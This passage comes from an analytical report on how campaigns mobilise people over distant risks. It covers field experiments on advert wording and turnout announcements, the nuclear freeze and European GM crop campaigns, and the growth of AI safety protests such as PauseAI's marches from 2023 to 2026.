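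Few people clicked on any version. On her blog about oceanography and teaching, Glessmer (2026) points out in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026) on “Tell don’t ask”* that even the best combination had a click rate of about 2% in the most responsive city and about 1.5% in the other two. At those rates, a campaign that shows its best advert to 10,000 people can expect 150 to 200 clicks.

In *Tell, don't ask*, an interview about the trial, Shreedhar (2026) says that the researchers couldn't measure how many of those people went to a talk, and that there is a big gap between clicking and showing up. Some users may have clicked out of curiosity, or to confirm their low opinion of the movement. If one in fifteen of those who clicked went to a talk, 10,000 views of the advert would bring in 10 to 13 people. One in fifteen is roughly the share of willing people who signed a petition in the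 survey on AI and jobs.

With such low rates, a trial needs a very large sample to compare messages. Six versions in three cities make 18 groups, each with about 19,000 users if they were equal in size. At that size, chance would rarely produce a difference as large as that between 1.5% and 1.8%. However, Facebook may have biased the comparison, because its software tends to show adverts to the users most likely to respond, so each version may have reached slightly different people.

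The polite adverts got fewer clicks than the blunt ones, but the trial did not show that they put anyone off attending, so Shreedhar's own summary, that "asking nicely backfires", goes too far. She thinks politeness sounds wrong in an emergency and makes people doubt that there is one. This explanation is plausible and would apply to AI as well, but the trial did not test it.

People in Cardiff responded least, although the city faces a higher risk of flooding. Shreedhar suggests that people won't respond to a risk unless they know about it and connect it with climate change. So people can have a direct stake in a policy and still ignore a campaign for it.

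The people who respond differ from the public as a whole. Users aged 45 and over were more likely to click on Extinction Rebellion's adverts. In a trial with a Bulgarian environmental campaign, Foos, Kostadinov and colleagues found that Facebook users who were active in environmental causes were more likely to sign up (*Does Social Media Promote Civic Activism?*).

A large percentage increase can reflect a small change in behaviour. *Mobilising climate action with moral appeals in a smartphone-based 8-week field experiment* reports that moral arguments raised the rate of civic and political climate action by 34%. Participants who received the arguments recorded at least one such action on 18 of the 56 days, compared with 16 in the control group. Looking up information about climate change counted as an action. Participants had agreed to use an app for eight weeks, so they were much keener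 than the average person on a campaign's mailing list.

### Hong Kong students who learned how many others would march

Every campaign has to decide whether to tell people how many others are taking part. Hearing that many others will take part will attract more people if participation by others makes them more willing to act (strategic complements), but will let people stay at home if it makes them less willing (strategic substitutes).

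Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested this in Hong Kong, where people marched for democracy every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go, and what share of the other students surveyed they thought would say yes. The day before the march, they told a random two thirds the true figure, 17%. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. The students earned money for answering the surveys and for guessing accurately, but not for marching.

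The effect of the news depended on what a student had guessed. Students who had guessed too low now expected more of the others to march, by about 4.5 percentage points, and those who had guessed too high expected fewer, by about 9.5 points. The percentages that the researchers give for each group work out at these numbers of people:

| First guess | Heard the true figure | Students | Marched |
|---|---|---|---|
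| Below 17% | No | 288 | 10 (3.5%) |
| Below 17% | Yes | 585 | 8 (1.4%) |
| Above 17% | No | 113 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Above 17% | Yes | 248 | 18 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that more people were going to the march than they had thought became 2.1 percentage points less likely to go, while those who learned that fewer were going became 6.4 points more likely. Both groups treated other people's participation as a substitute for their own.

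Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. The fall of 2.1 points could be due to chance, while the true rise in the other group was probably between 3 and 10 points. But the two results come from different students and are consistent, which makes the direction more believable than either result would alone.

The researchers also relied on the students' own reports of whether they had marched. Some students might have hidden it out of fear, though in a separate test about as many expressed support for independence when asked directly as when the method concealed their individual answers. Others might have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. But that should have made students who heard that marching was popular more likely to say they had marched, and they were less likely to say so.

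Three things could explain why expecting a larger crowd kept students at home. They thought a bigger march was more likely to succeed, so those who expected a good turnout could leave the work to others. They also thought a bigger march was more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. And joining a small march may show friends more commitment than joining a large one.

Cantoni and colleagues expect substitutes mainly in long-running movements that make demands of partly democratic governments, and think complements are more likely in a single decisive protest that either topples a dictator or ends with the movement crushed. Campaigns for AI regulation in Britain or the United States look more like the long-running kind, since anyone who misses one march can join the next. But their marchers have much less reason to fear a crackdown, which removes one possible cause of the Hong Kong result.

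The march also illustrates the intention-action gap, since about 17% of the students planned to go and 3% went. A bookseller whom the mainland authorities had arrested was supposed to lead the march but withdrew that morning because of threats, which may have kept some people away.

### Canvassers and protesters in Europe

Hensel, Hermle and colleagues (2018), in *Political Activists as Free-Riders*, had a better measure of behaviour. They worked with a major party in a Western European country and agreed not to name either. The party wanted volunteers to canvass by knocking on voters' doors and to record each door in a phone app. About eight weeks before a national election, 1,411 supporters filled in a party survey without knowing that it contained an experiment. A random half read that 37% of party members intended to canvass.

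Active supporters planned 1.1 fewer days than the control group's average of 3.4 after learning that others planned to do more than they had thought. The app recorded about 14 fewer doors per person than in the control group, which averaged 38, but the true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to 29.

The difference appeared only in the last two weeks of the campaign, when canvassing was busiest. It is a little surprising that one sentence in a survey still had an effect nearly two months later. The journal version, *Political Activists as Free Riders* (Hager, Hensel and colleagues, 2023), also found that both intentions and canvassing fell.

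The canvassers also treated other people's efforts as a substitute for their own, but they mostly did less rather than giving up. The effect was larger among those who had canvassed less before, felt less attached to the party and knew fewer people in it. Someone with friends in the local branch probably has reasons to turn up that don't depend on whether the party needs another volunteer.

The same team studied both sides of two German protests, in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. In each city the AfD, a far-right party, held a march and a left-wing alliance organised a counter-protest. The researchers found 1,464 likely protesters through Facebook adverts and showed each of them a high or a low forecast of the turnout on each side. In Berlin, the forecasts were 10,000 and 5,000.

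Right-wing participants who read the high forecast for their own march were 6.1 points less likely to say they would go, so acts were substitutes on the right. Left-wing participants who read the high forecast for theirs were 5.8 points more likely to say so, which made acts complements on the left. Forecasts for the opposing side made no clear difference to either group. These figures measure intentions. The researchers asked protesters to send photos of themselves at the protest, but few did in Berlin and nobody did in Erfurt. The Berlin photos showed the same pattern, though only the left-wing result was statistically significant.

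The left-wing participants knew more people who had protested, and were more likely to call protests fun. Berlin's nightclubs helped to organise the counter-protest, which featured electronic music. Most Germans also disapproved of the AfD's marchers, while more people praised the counter-protesters than condemned them. Any of these differences could explain why a big crowd attracted one side and not the other, but the researchers did not randomise friends, music or public approval, so the explanation is tentative. Experience seems to have mattered as well, because on the right the high forecast deterred people about five times as much if they had never protested before.

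Public approval might help an AI march recruit people, since most people favour regulation. Friendship would help less, because most of those people have probably never met anyone who marched about AI. Newcomers with no direct stake and no friends in the movement are most likely to let others march instead.

### Should a campaign advertise its numbers?

Campaigns usually announce large numbers in the hope of attracting more people. The Hong Kong figures suggest that an accurate announcement would have changed who marched but had little effect on the total. If the researchers had told all 1,234 students that 17% planned to march, about 18 who had guessed too low would have stayed at home, and about 23 who had guessed too high would have joined. The net gain would have been five marchers, with a margin of error of more than 20 in either direction.

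If people are less likely to march when they expect others to, an announcement that exaggerates turnout should recruit fewer of them. A higher figure leads more people to conclude that enough others are already going, and fewer to conclude that the march is short of people.

Campaigns might therefore do better to say how many more people they need. Suppose a lawmaker has said she will meet constituents once 1,000 of them have written, and 900 have. An email can then say that 100 more letters would be enough. That makes each reader's letter seem more likely to matter, whereas announcing thousands of letters may suggest that no more are needed. None of these trials tested such a message, so this advice is only a guess based on the theory and on how the students behaved.

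A campaign can also tell different people different true things. News of a large turnout is probably safest to share with members of a local group, who will see their friends there. Strangers on a mailing list may respond better to news of a shortfall. Lawmakers also see these numbers, and a figure that discourages volunteers may impress them.

### Personal invitations

If friends and loyalty reduce free-riding, a campaign might do better to build relationships than to improve its adverts. The political scientist Hahrie Han tested a version of this idea in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism* (2016). Most earlier research studied what kind of person becomes an activist, but Han ran three field experiments that varied how an organisation approached people. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when the approach was relational, treating them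 as people the organisation wanted to know and hear from.

These results help with a weakness in the European trials, where canvassers with friends in the party may have been more committed to begin with, and the friendships may have had nothing to do with their reaction. Han varied the approach at random, so the recipients' character can't explain the difference.

Research on elections also suggests that personal contact is powerful. Cantoni and colleagues compare their results with a 2000 study of American voters by Alan Gerber and Donald Green. In that study, among people who would not otherwise have voted, a posted reminder got about 1% to vote and a home visit got about 16%. Later trials have mostly found smaller effects from visits. Voting is also an easier request than lobbying about AI, because most people already think they ought to vote.

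Personal contact takes far more of volunteers' time. A volunteer who talks to ten people in an evening would need 1,000 evenings to reach as many people as one modest Facebook campaign. Han's earlier book, *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), describes how the most active local chapters of two American associations increased the number of people who could hold those conversations. As well as asking people for single acts, they trained volunteers to take on responsibility and recruit others. This could in principle work in PauseAI's local groups, but not through a web form that sends a letter in a minute, because the person who fills it in never meets anyone.

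### When a direct stake gets in the way

In *American Insecurity* (2015), the political scientist Adam Seth Levine argued that people often give less to a cause once they see what they personally could lose. He wanted to know why so few of the millions of Americans who worry about medical bills or losing their jobs organise politically over these problems.

Levine argued that appeals about problems such as job loss remind people of their own insecurity. The reminder can make the issue seem more important, but it can also make people feel that they can't spare the money they are being asked to give. Levine called this rhetoric self-undermining. In survey and field experiments, he found that it could lower people's willingness to give money, and in some cases time, to a cause that would help them.

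The formula pB + D > C shows why a message's effect on the perceived cost of acting can easily outweigh its effect on the perceived benefit. In the earlier example, a worker with a $50,000 job at stake could expect to gain only half a cent from acting. A message that doubles the apparent value of the job adds another half a cent. If the same message makes a $20 donation feel like $21, it adds $1 to the perceived cost, 200 times what it adds to the expected benefit.

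This is a problem for campaigners who plan to raise money through fears about AI and jobs. Messages about jobs came first in Trippenbach and colleagues' ranking, but the workers who fear automation most may start saving, or spend their money and time on retraining. Retired people have no job to lose, which could be one reason why the pessimistic speech about AI and jobs made people over 65 more willing to sign a petition, though Battiston and colleagues did not test this.

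People without a direct stake may be better donors to a campaign about jobs than the workers it is meant to protect, because the campaign reminds those workers that they are short of cash. The effect should be weaker for petitions, which take a minute to sign and require no money. It may not apply at all to warnings about bioweapons or loss of control, because these don't remind people about money.

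### What an AI trial could borrow

None of these trials was about AI regulation. Campaign groups often test versions of their emails without publishing the results, so one may have run a similar trial on AI regulation.

*From Exposure to Action*, by Rasmussen and Rødland, has a good design to copy. They worked with an international campaign group on protecting the Amazon around the 2025 climate summit. They sent 200,000 people emails that differed in appeal, framing and tone but had the same pictures and the same request. The main outcome was whether people drafted a message to policymakers. They also tested the same features in a survey experiment in Brazil, Britain and the United States, so the behaviour of paid participants can be compared with that of people on a mailing list. They use a language model to help analyse which arguments people make in their own messages.

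An AI campaign with a mailing list of that size could test whether its supporters treat other people's actions as a substitute for their own or as a reason to join in. It would tell a random half of the list how many people had already written to their representatives, and tell the other half how many more letters it needed. If 1 person in 200 wrote, each half would produce about 500 letters, and a gap of more than about 60 would be unlikely to be due to chance. The campaign would need to repeat the trial with people outside the list, because those on it have already shown more interest than most.

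Until someone does this, the low response rates are probably the finding from climate campaigns most likely to apply to AI safety. An organiser who buys adverts for an AI safety meeting should plan for one or two clicks per hundred viewers and far fewer attendees. A blunt instruction may also be worth trying, even if supporters say they would rather be asked politely.

The flood picture is harder to replace, because many people in Britain have seen a flooded street and nobody has seen an AI system escape human control. A picture of a data centre would show viewers something real and local, and might well get more clicks than a picture of a robot. But it would also attract people who only want the data centre built somewhere else.

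## Earlier mass campaigns over distant risks: nuclear weapons and GM crops

In June 1982, at least half a million people marched in New York to demand an end to the nuclear arms race, though no American city had ever suffered a nuclear attack. In the late 1990s, millions of Europeans turned against genetically modified (GM) crops, though nobody had shown that they made anyone ill. Neither risk was confined to particular people. Neither campaign had a control group, so it is hard to tell what any one speech or leaflet achieved. But both campaigns lasted for years and drew responses from governments, which no seven-minute experiment can reproduce.

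### A demand that fitted on a ballot paper

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg told them that most Americans would support the demand if it applied to both countries. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" asked the two governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. It left the harder question of how to reduce existing arsenals for later (Facing South, 1982). Forsberg told TIME, in *Thinking About The Unthinkable*, that the goal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people".

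Calling for a bilateral freeze answered the objection that America would disarm alone, but no American government could deliver such a freeze by itself. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) cites polls from 1982 in which as many as eight in ten people supported a freeze, and about as many doubted that the Soviet Union would honour one. Campaigners who want the United States and China to agree on a ban on superintelligence face the same difficulty.

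Hardly anyone noticed the Call when it came out in April 1980. Forsberg planned to win over peace groups first, then churches, unions and professional bodies, then the wider public, and to enter electoral politics only at the end. Activists in western Massachusetts were too impatient to wait and put the freeze to voters in three state senate districts that November. It won 59% of the vote (Cortright, *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now*, 2022) and carried 59 of the 62 towns. An interviewee in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* recalls that most towns in the area also voted for Ronald Reagan, who had promised a military build-up.

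Organisers elsewhere copied the method because a town meeting or city council could debate a freeze resolution in an evening. In March 1982, 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont voted for the freeze. The national campaign had turned down offers from East Coast peace groups and put its headquarters in St. Louis so that it would look like a movement of ordinary Americans.

### Churches, a march and ten state ballots

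Much of the campaign's reach came from existing organisations. The National Council of Churches, most large Protestant denominations and 25 national labour unions endorsed the freeze. Wittner also lists the Roman Catholic Church, but Cortright points out that the American bishops never formally endorsed the freeze. Their 1983 pastoral letter called for bilateral agreements to halt the testing, production and deployment of new weapons, in almost the same words as the Call. A church or union branch can offer an organiser a hall, a mailing list and members who know each other. Such friendships seemed to make party canvassers less likely to leave the work to others.

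The New York march on 12 June 1982 drew 500,000 to 750,000 people by the estimates Overpeck gives, and nearly a million according to Wittner. The campaign also delivered petitions with more than 2.3 million signatures to the American and Soviet missions at the United Nations.

That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of American voters. It lost in Arizona and three of the local votes, and won everywhere else. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group, says about 18 million people voted, 10.7 million of them in favour.

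These figures let us estimate how much of the support turned into action. There were about 170 million American adults in 1982, and an average of 72% supported the freeze in polls, or about 122 million people.

| What supporters did | Number | Share of supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the freeze in 1982 | 10.7 million | about 26% of those who had the chance |
| Signed the petition | 2.3 million | about 2% |
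| Marched in New York | 0.5 to 1 million | 0.4% to 0.8% |

The vote drew by far the most people, and it was also the easiest of the three actions. Most voters were already at the polling station to choose governors and members of Congress, so voting on the freeze took a few extra seconds. A referendum also counts people who would never join a march, so lawmakers can learn more about the typical voter from it. This mattered because many Americans distrusted the marchers. In a poll for TIME, 54% thought the movement mostly involved people who had often protested before, and only 32% saw it as a genuine grass-roots drive.

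About 78% of poll respondents with an opinion favoured the freeze, compared with about 60% of those who voted on it. The places that held referendums may have differed from the rest of the country, but the freeze also had determined opponents by then. Reagan told Californians that it would leave the country open to nuclear blackmail, and The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* describes a 25-minute film featuring the defence secretary, scheduled for television in 40 states. A campaign for AI regulation with 65% support in polls would probably lose some of it once opponents paid for advertisements.

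### What Congress and Reagan did

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. The House of Representatives rejected a version by 204 votes to 202 that August, and passed another by 278 to 149 in May 1983. The referendums took place between the two votes, as did an election in which the Democrats, helped by a recession, gained 26 House seats. Those gains can explain only part of the 76 extra votes. Some members may have responded to the referendums, but the resolution had also become easier to support. It was not binding, and Cortright describes its language as muddled and contradictory after many amendments. The Republican-led Senate defeated a similar resolution, and the United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze.

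Forsberg had not wanted a vote in Congress so early. The campaign then became involved in party politics when every major Democratic presidential candidate endorsed the freeze in 1984, and Reagan won the election by a landslide. The historian Henry Maar thinks this defeat irreparably damaged the campaign. Cortright, who reviewed Maar's book and had led one of the allied peace groups, thinks Maar overstates the damage, since membership of such groups kept rising.

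Reagan's language had changed by then. On 17 April 1982, about a month after the senators' announcement, he said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. But he kept attacking the campaign, and in November he claimed that foreign agents had helped to start it. The FBI found no evidence of this.

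The White House also organised against the freeze, setting up an interdepartmental group to regain control of the debate, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. Robert McFarlane, who chaired the group, later told Wittner he had seen the campaign as a threat to funding for new weapons and possibly to Reagan's re-election. Officials talked more about peace partly to defeat the freeze, so the change in language was not simply a concession.

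### How much did the campaign cause?

Wittner argues that public pressure made Reagan change his rhetoric and then his policies, and that Western peace groups influenced Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985. By the early 1990s the two countries had agreed to large cuts in their nuclear arsenals and stopped testing, so Wittner thinks the activists largely got what they wanted.

Griffith (2025), reviewing Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade*, thinks that historians like her exaggerate the influence of grassroots campaigns. Reagan wanted to eliminate medium-range missiles, not freeze them. On this account, he reached the 1987 treaty by doing the opposite of what the freeze campaign asked. He put hundreds of new missiles in Western Europe over the protesters' objections, then traded them away.

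According to a review by Peterson (2018), William Knoblauch's *Nuclear Freeze in a Cold War* argues that authors, film-makers and celebrities mattered because they alarmed the lower-level officials who handled the Reagan administration's public relations. Those officials then toned down what the administration said about surviving a nuclear war. Peterson objects that Reagan may already have hated nuclear weapons when he took office, in which case activists were pushing him towards a goal he already had.

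The evidence that the freeze campaign changed Reagan's words is much stronger than the evidence that it led to the treaties. His language changed soon after the freeze reached Congress, and former officials say the campaign worried them. Nobody knows what Reagan would have done with Gorbachev in power and no freeze movement, so the campaign can't be credited with the treaties. Reagan had also proposed eliminating medium-range missiles as early as November 1981, when the White House was still more concerned about protests in Europe than at home. Protest may well have influenced that proposal, but most of the protesters were European.

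### What "The Day After" did to its viewers

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, to an estimated 80 to 100 million people. The film came after the great march, the referendums and the House vote, so it cannot have produced them, although campaigners often cite it as proof that a vivid story can mobilise the public.

Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed random national samples by telephone before and after the film on the evening it was broadcast. They also examined how many people contacted the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. The film did not greatly change views of nuclear weapons or start a new antinuclear movement. The one surprising change was a rise in support for Reagan. Overpeck cites a George Washington University poll, possibly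 from the same research, in which support for the nuclear freeze stayed the same.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked different questions. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people, especially viewers, became more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. But they also became less confident that their actions would help, which means a lower p in the earlier formula, pB + D > C.

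Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched. Schofield and Pavelchak suggest that the publicity around the film affected everyone. That is plausible, but the changes could also have come from other news, such as the Soviet walkout from the missile talks three days after the broadcast. In a smaller study, *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) questioned 63 students before and after the film and found that they became more negative about nuclear weapons, but students who chose to watch may have differed from those who didn't.

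These findings are compatible because people can worry more about nuclear war, and even intend to act, without changing their minds about the freeze or contacting anyone. The White House received so many calls that its operators needed a day to count them, but ABC reported only about 1,000, a tiny number for such a large audience, and the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

Freeze groups had tried to give viewers something to do by holding viewing parties and vigils and sending out discussion kits. One group wanted to advertise a free telephone number during the film, but ABC refused to show the advertisement then or for 48 hours afterwards. Most viewers therefore saw the danger but no request to act. Nobody knows whether advertising the number would have made a difference, but requests mattered a great deal in the petition experiments.

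The film may have mattered more through its effect on Reagan, who saw it about a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to a stark reversal in his rhetoric and policy. But Reagan had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won. In the same diary entry, which Mental Floss quotes at greater length, he also wrote that America must do all it can "to have a deterrent", and Overpeck finds no immediate change in his foreign policy. If the film did influence Reagan, that would be evidence that films can sway presidents, which is quite different from mobilising the public.

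### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

In the mid-1980s most Europeans had never heard of genetic modification, although some environmental groups were already questioning its safety. Then several alarming stories broke close together. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people through beef. American GM soya reached European ports the same year, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly.

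None of this was evidence that GM food was dangerous. But many people gave little weight to official assurances about food, because British ministers had spent years telling them that beef was safe. Newspapers also became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

The protests against GM crops were mostly small, and there seem to have been no marches of tens of thousands of people. Activists dressed as superheroes occupied offices of Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, and others undressed at a world food summit. Some destroyed fields of experimental crops, which made trials more expensive to guard, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. Ordinary people took part mainly through their choices about which food to buy.

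Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, handed out leaflets and pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, agreed in March 1998, and other large European retailers had done the same by the spring of 1999. Monsanto spent about $5 million on a European advertising campaign in 1998 but did not win shoppers back.

Governments had begun to act before the shops did. From 1997, several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved, and in some of them Green parties or other sympathetic politicians were in government. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the rules were stricter. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, enough to block an approval, which needed 62. The European Commission had legal ways to push approvals through but stopped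 using them. The result was a de facto moratorium that lasted until 2004. Biotechnology companies by then supported stricter Europe-wide rules, which they preferred to a different ban in every country.

Supermarkets therefore didn't start the change in policy, but they showed ministers that a ban would upset few voters. The effects have lasted. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on little more than 100,000 hectares, compared with over 70 million in the United States.

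The campaign's success doesn't show that it was right about the danger, because a movement can mobilise people over a risk that turns out to be small. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences reviewed the research and found no good evidence that the GM foods on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

### Why shopping was so easy

Shoppers who worried about GM soya could buy a different tin of soup. They didn't have to attend a meeting or write a letter, and they often paid no more, since GM ingredients had made food only slightly cheaper and had few other benefits for shoppers. They did need to know which tins contained GM ingredients, so campaigners also fought for labels.

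Avoiding GM food also gave shoppers a personal benefit. A letter to a minister had a tiny chance of changing the law, but a shopper who didn't buy a soup with GM ingredients was certain not to eat it, however many other people joined in. For that purpose, the boycott had no free-rider problem.

Shops also respond to a much smaller minority than governments do. Suppose a supermarket makes a 3% profit on the £2,500 a customer spends there each year, or £75, and GM ingredients save it 10p a year per customer. Losing one customer in 750 over GM ingredients would cancel the saving, whereas a politician can usually ignore one voter in 750. These numbers are invented, but the actual saving to shops was small.

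Nobody can avoid frontier AI risk in this way. Boycotting a chatbot could cost its maker money, but boycotters would be no safer than anyone else, so the free-rider problem would return.

### The two cases side by side

| | Nuclear freeze | GM crops in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Vivid precedent | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Mad cow disease, a different danger |
| Simple demand | Both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying | Take GM food off the shelves and approve no more crops |
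| Existing organisations | Churches, unions, peace groups, town meetings | Environmental and consumer groups, some farmers |
| Allies among elites | Senators, clergy, hundreds of city councils | Ministers and Green parties in government |
| Cheap act with visible effect | Voting on a question already on the ballot | Buying another product |

Nuclear campaigners could point to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while opponents of GM crops benefited from public alarm over BSE, a cattle disease unrelated to genetic engineering. This suggests that a precedent can help a campaign even if it involves a different danger, as long as it makes people doubt assurances of safety. That is encouraging for AI campaigners, who may not have to wait for an AI disaster to win public support.

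The two movements' allies probably explain much of the difference in their results. Both movements had popular demands and organisations to spread them. But opponents of GM crops had allies in governments that could block an approval, while the nuclear freeze campaign had allies who could pass resolutions but faced opponents in the White House. The AI movement is much smaller than either and has few allies with the power to block approvals.

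The easy acts also differed in what they could achieve. A vote for the freeze added to an official count but could not stop any missiles, because the referendums were advisory. Each lost sale took a little money from a company that could solve the problem by changing its suppliers. American AI campaigners could copy the freeze by putting AI questions on local ballots, where a sympathetic voter would need only a few seconds to support them.

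### What two successes cannot prove

The five rows of the table are not a reliable guide to making a campaign succeed, because people who want lessons for a new movement usually study old ones that changed something. Historians rarely write about groups that campaigned for a couple of years and then disbanded.

Suppose there have been 100 campaigns over distant risks, of which 10 succeeded, and 8 of those 10 had a simple demand. If 72 of the 90 failures also had one, then campaigns succeeded 10% of the time with or without a simple demand, and simplicity made no difference. If only 18 of the failures had one, then 31% of the campaigns with a simple demand succeeded, compared with 3% of the others. Someone who studied only the ten successes would see the same eight simple demands in both cases. (The numbers are again invented, since nobody seems to have made such a count.)

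The nuclear freeze campaign won referendums and probably changed how a president spoke, but the freeze itself never happened. Whether the campaign counts as a success depends on how much credit it deserves for the later treaties, which historians dispute.

The campaign against GM crops failed in the United States, where activists fought the same companies over the same crops. They had no mad cow scare in 1996 and no Green ministers, and most American shoppers couldn't tell which products contained GM ingredients because the law did not require labels. Any of these differences could explain why they lost, but because they all occurred together, we can't tell from this comparison which condition an AI campaign would most need.

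## Marches, petitions and sign-ups over AI, 2023 to 2026

The AI safety movement is far smaller and younger than the campaigns against nuclear weapons and GM crops. PauseAI, its best-known protest group, is a federation of national chapters that want a worldwide halt to frontier AI development until researchers know how to make it safe. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that only two people came to the group's first protest in Britain, in 2023. They were Alistair Stewart, who had organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now runs PauseAI UK.

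### How many people marched

A list of early protests by PauseAI has 14 entries between May and November 2023, in cities including London, San Francisco, New York and Melbourne, but gives no attendance figures. In October 2023 the group planned protests in seven places in six countries on one day. The announcement, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, promised "camaraderie and drinks afterward", which should raise D, the satisfaction of acting. A Wired report from May 2024, quoted in Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?*, said about 20 people, mostly young men, attended a London protest.

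Crowds grew in 2026, when PauseAI UK teamed up with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how Britain uses AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* names Pull the Plug's founders as Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who helped found Extinction Rebellion. On 28 February the two groups marched past the London offices of several AI companies. Their main demand, according to a press release from PauseAI (2026), was that the companies' heads publicly support a pause.

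A group called Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco in March and July. It wants an international agreement, including China, that would stop companies training more powerful models but let people keep using existing ones, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Irreplaceable held a walkout on 20 October, with rallies in 50 American cities and campuses, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). On 21 November, PauseAI UK's supporters marched from the BBC to Downing Street, as News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reported. A correspondent for the Russian state news agency TASS separately counted the marchers, according to Подмосковье сегодня's *«Поставьте ИИ на паузу». У резиденции премьера Британии прошел митинг против ИИ*.

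| Protest | Press count | Count by organisers or supporters |
|---|---|---|
| London, 2023 | none | 2 |
| London, May 2024 | about 20 | none |
| London, 28 February 2026 | about 300 at the peak | more than 300 (PauseAI); 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | a few dozen to a couple of hundred | none |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | over 200 | none |
| San Francisco, 20 October 2026 | about two dozen | none |
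| London, 21 November 2026 | "hundreds" (A News); about 1,000 (TASS) | none |

The February figures of 300 and 500 can both be right, because some people left before others arrived. Transformer did not name the source of its 300, so that figure may not be independent of PauseAI's count. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalled marching with "thousands" that day, which is hard to believe because both organisers claimed far fewer.

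Nobody seems to have published a total for the October walkout. If every rally had drawn two dozen people, as the one outside OpenAI did, about 1,200 would have taken part. The marches of 2026 in Britain and the United States probably brought out a few thousand people, some more than once, whereas the nuclear freeze campaign brought at least half a million to New York in a day.

### How fast the marches grew

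Miller (2026) reports in *One year of PauseAI UK* that attendance at the group's protests has doubled about every seven months, though he advises against taking the exact figure seriously. At that rate, turnout would have grown from 300 in February to about 710 by 21 November. But about half of the February crowd were Pull the Plug supporters, and A News named only PauseAI UK as the organiser in November. If we count only the other 150 people in February, the same growth rate gives about 360 in November.

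"Hundreds" of marchers would fit either forecast, while TASS's figure of 1,000 would exceed both. The counts are therefore too rough to show whether the alarming news of that summer and autumn raised turnout above the existing trend.

Miller describes a scenario in which a serious but survivable AI disaster leads a million people to march in Westminster, and the prime minister agrees to negotiate a global pause. Steady growth alone would take almost seven years to turn 300 marchers into a million. A commenter on Miller's post put the chance of the scenario at 0.5%, multiplying a 50% chance that the protests keep growing, a 10% chance of such a disaster and a 10% chance that the government responds.

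Miller replied that a government would be much more likely to respond after a disaster, and he put the chance of a disaster at 30%. If the chance of a response were then 50%, the answer would be 7.5%, fifteen times the reader's estimate. A donor deciding whether to fund PauseAI UK because of this scenario would be relying mostly on guesses.

### Who takes part

In early 2026 PauseAI UK had only about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month on work behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 who would fairly reliably turn up when asked. Many members had never campaigned for anything before. In Lohmann's model, lawmakers learn most from people whose decision to protest depends on the evidence, so these newcomers might impress lawmakers more than the same number of veteran activists would.

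People joined the February march for many different reasons. Transformer's reporter met three picture-book authors and illustrators, one of whom had spent six hours making a flag that called AI "the thief of everything". A musician wanted a licensing scheme that would allow only legitimate uses of AI. A computing graduate was worried about extinction, although he doubted that current models had catastrophic abilities. Unlike the illustrators, he had no direct stake in AI policy. Many others mentioned data centres and water.

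The three marchers Yeni Şafak interviewed in November, aged 24, 33 and 60, all talked about extinction. That may be because the organiser, PauseAI UK, concentrates on future systems, or just because of which quotations the reporter chose.

San Francisco's protesters were closer to the AI industry. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes the March crowd as mostly men and nearly all white. The July crowd included students, AI workers and long-time residents. A lawmaker could learn something about the danger from marchers who build or study AI systems, but she would learn more about her voters from the illustrators and the musician.

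Alex McCoy, who works for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that campaigns should centre on the people AI already harms, because those people will fight the hardest. McCoy gave no figures to support this. Levine's experiments give a reason for caution, since people who were reminded of their own insecurity sometimes gave less to a cause that would help them.

### Petitions

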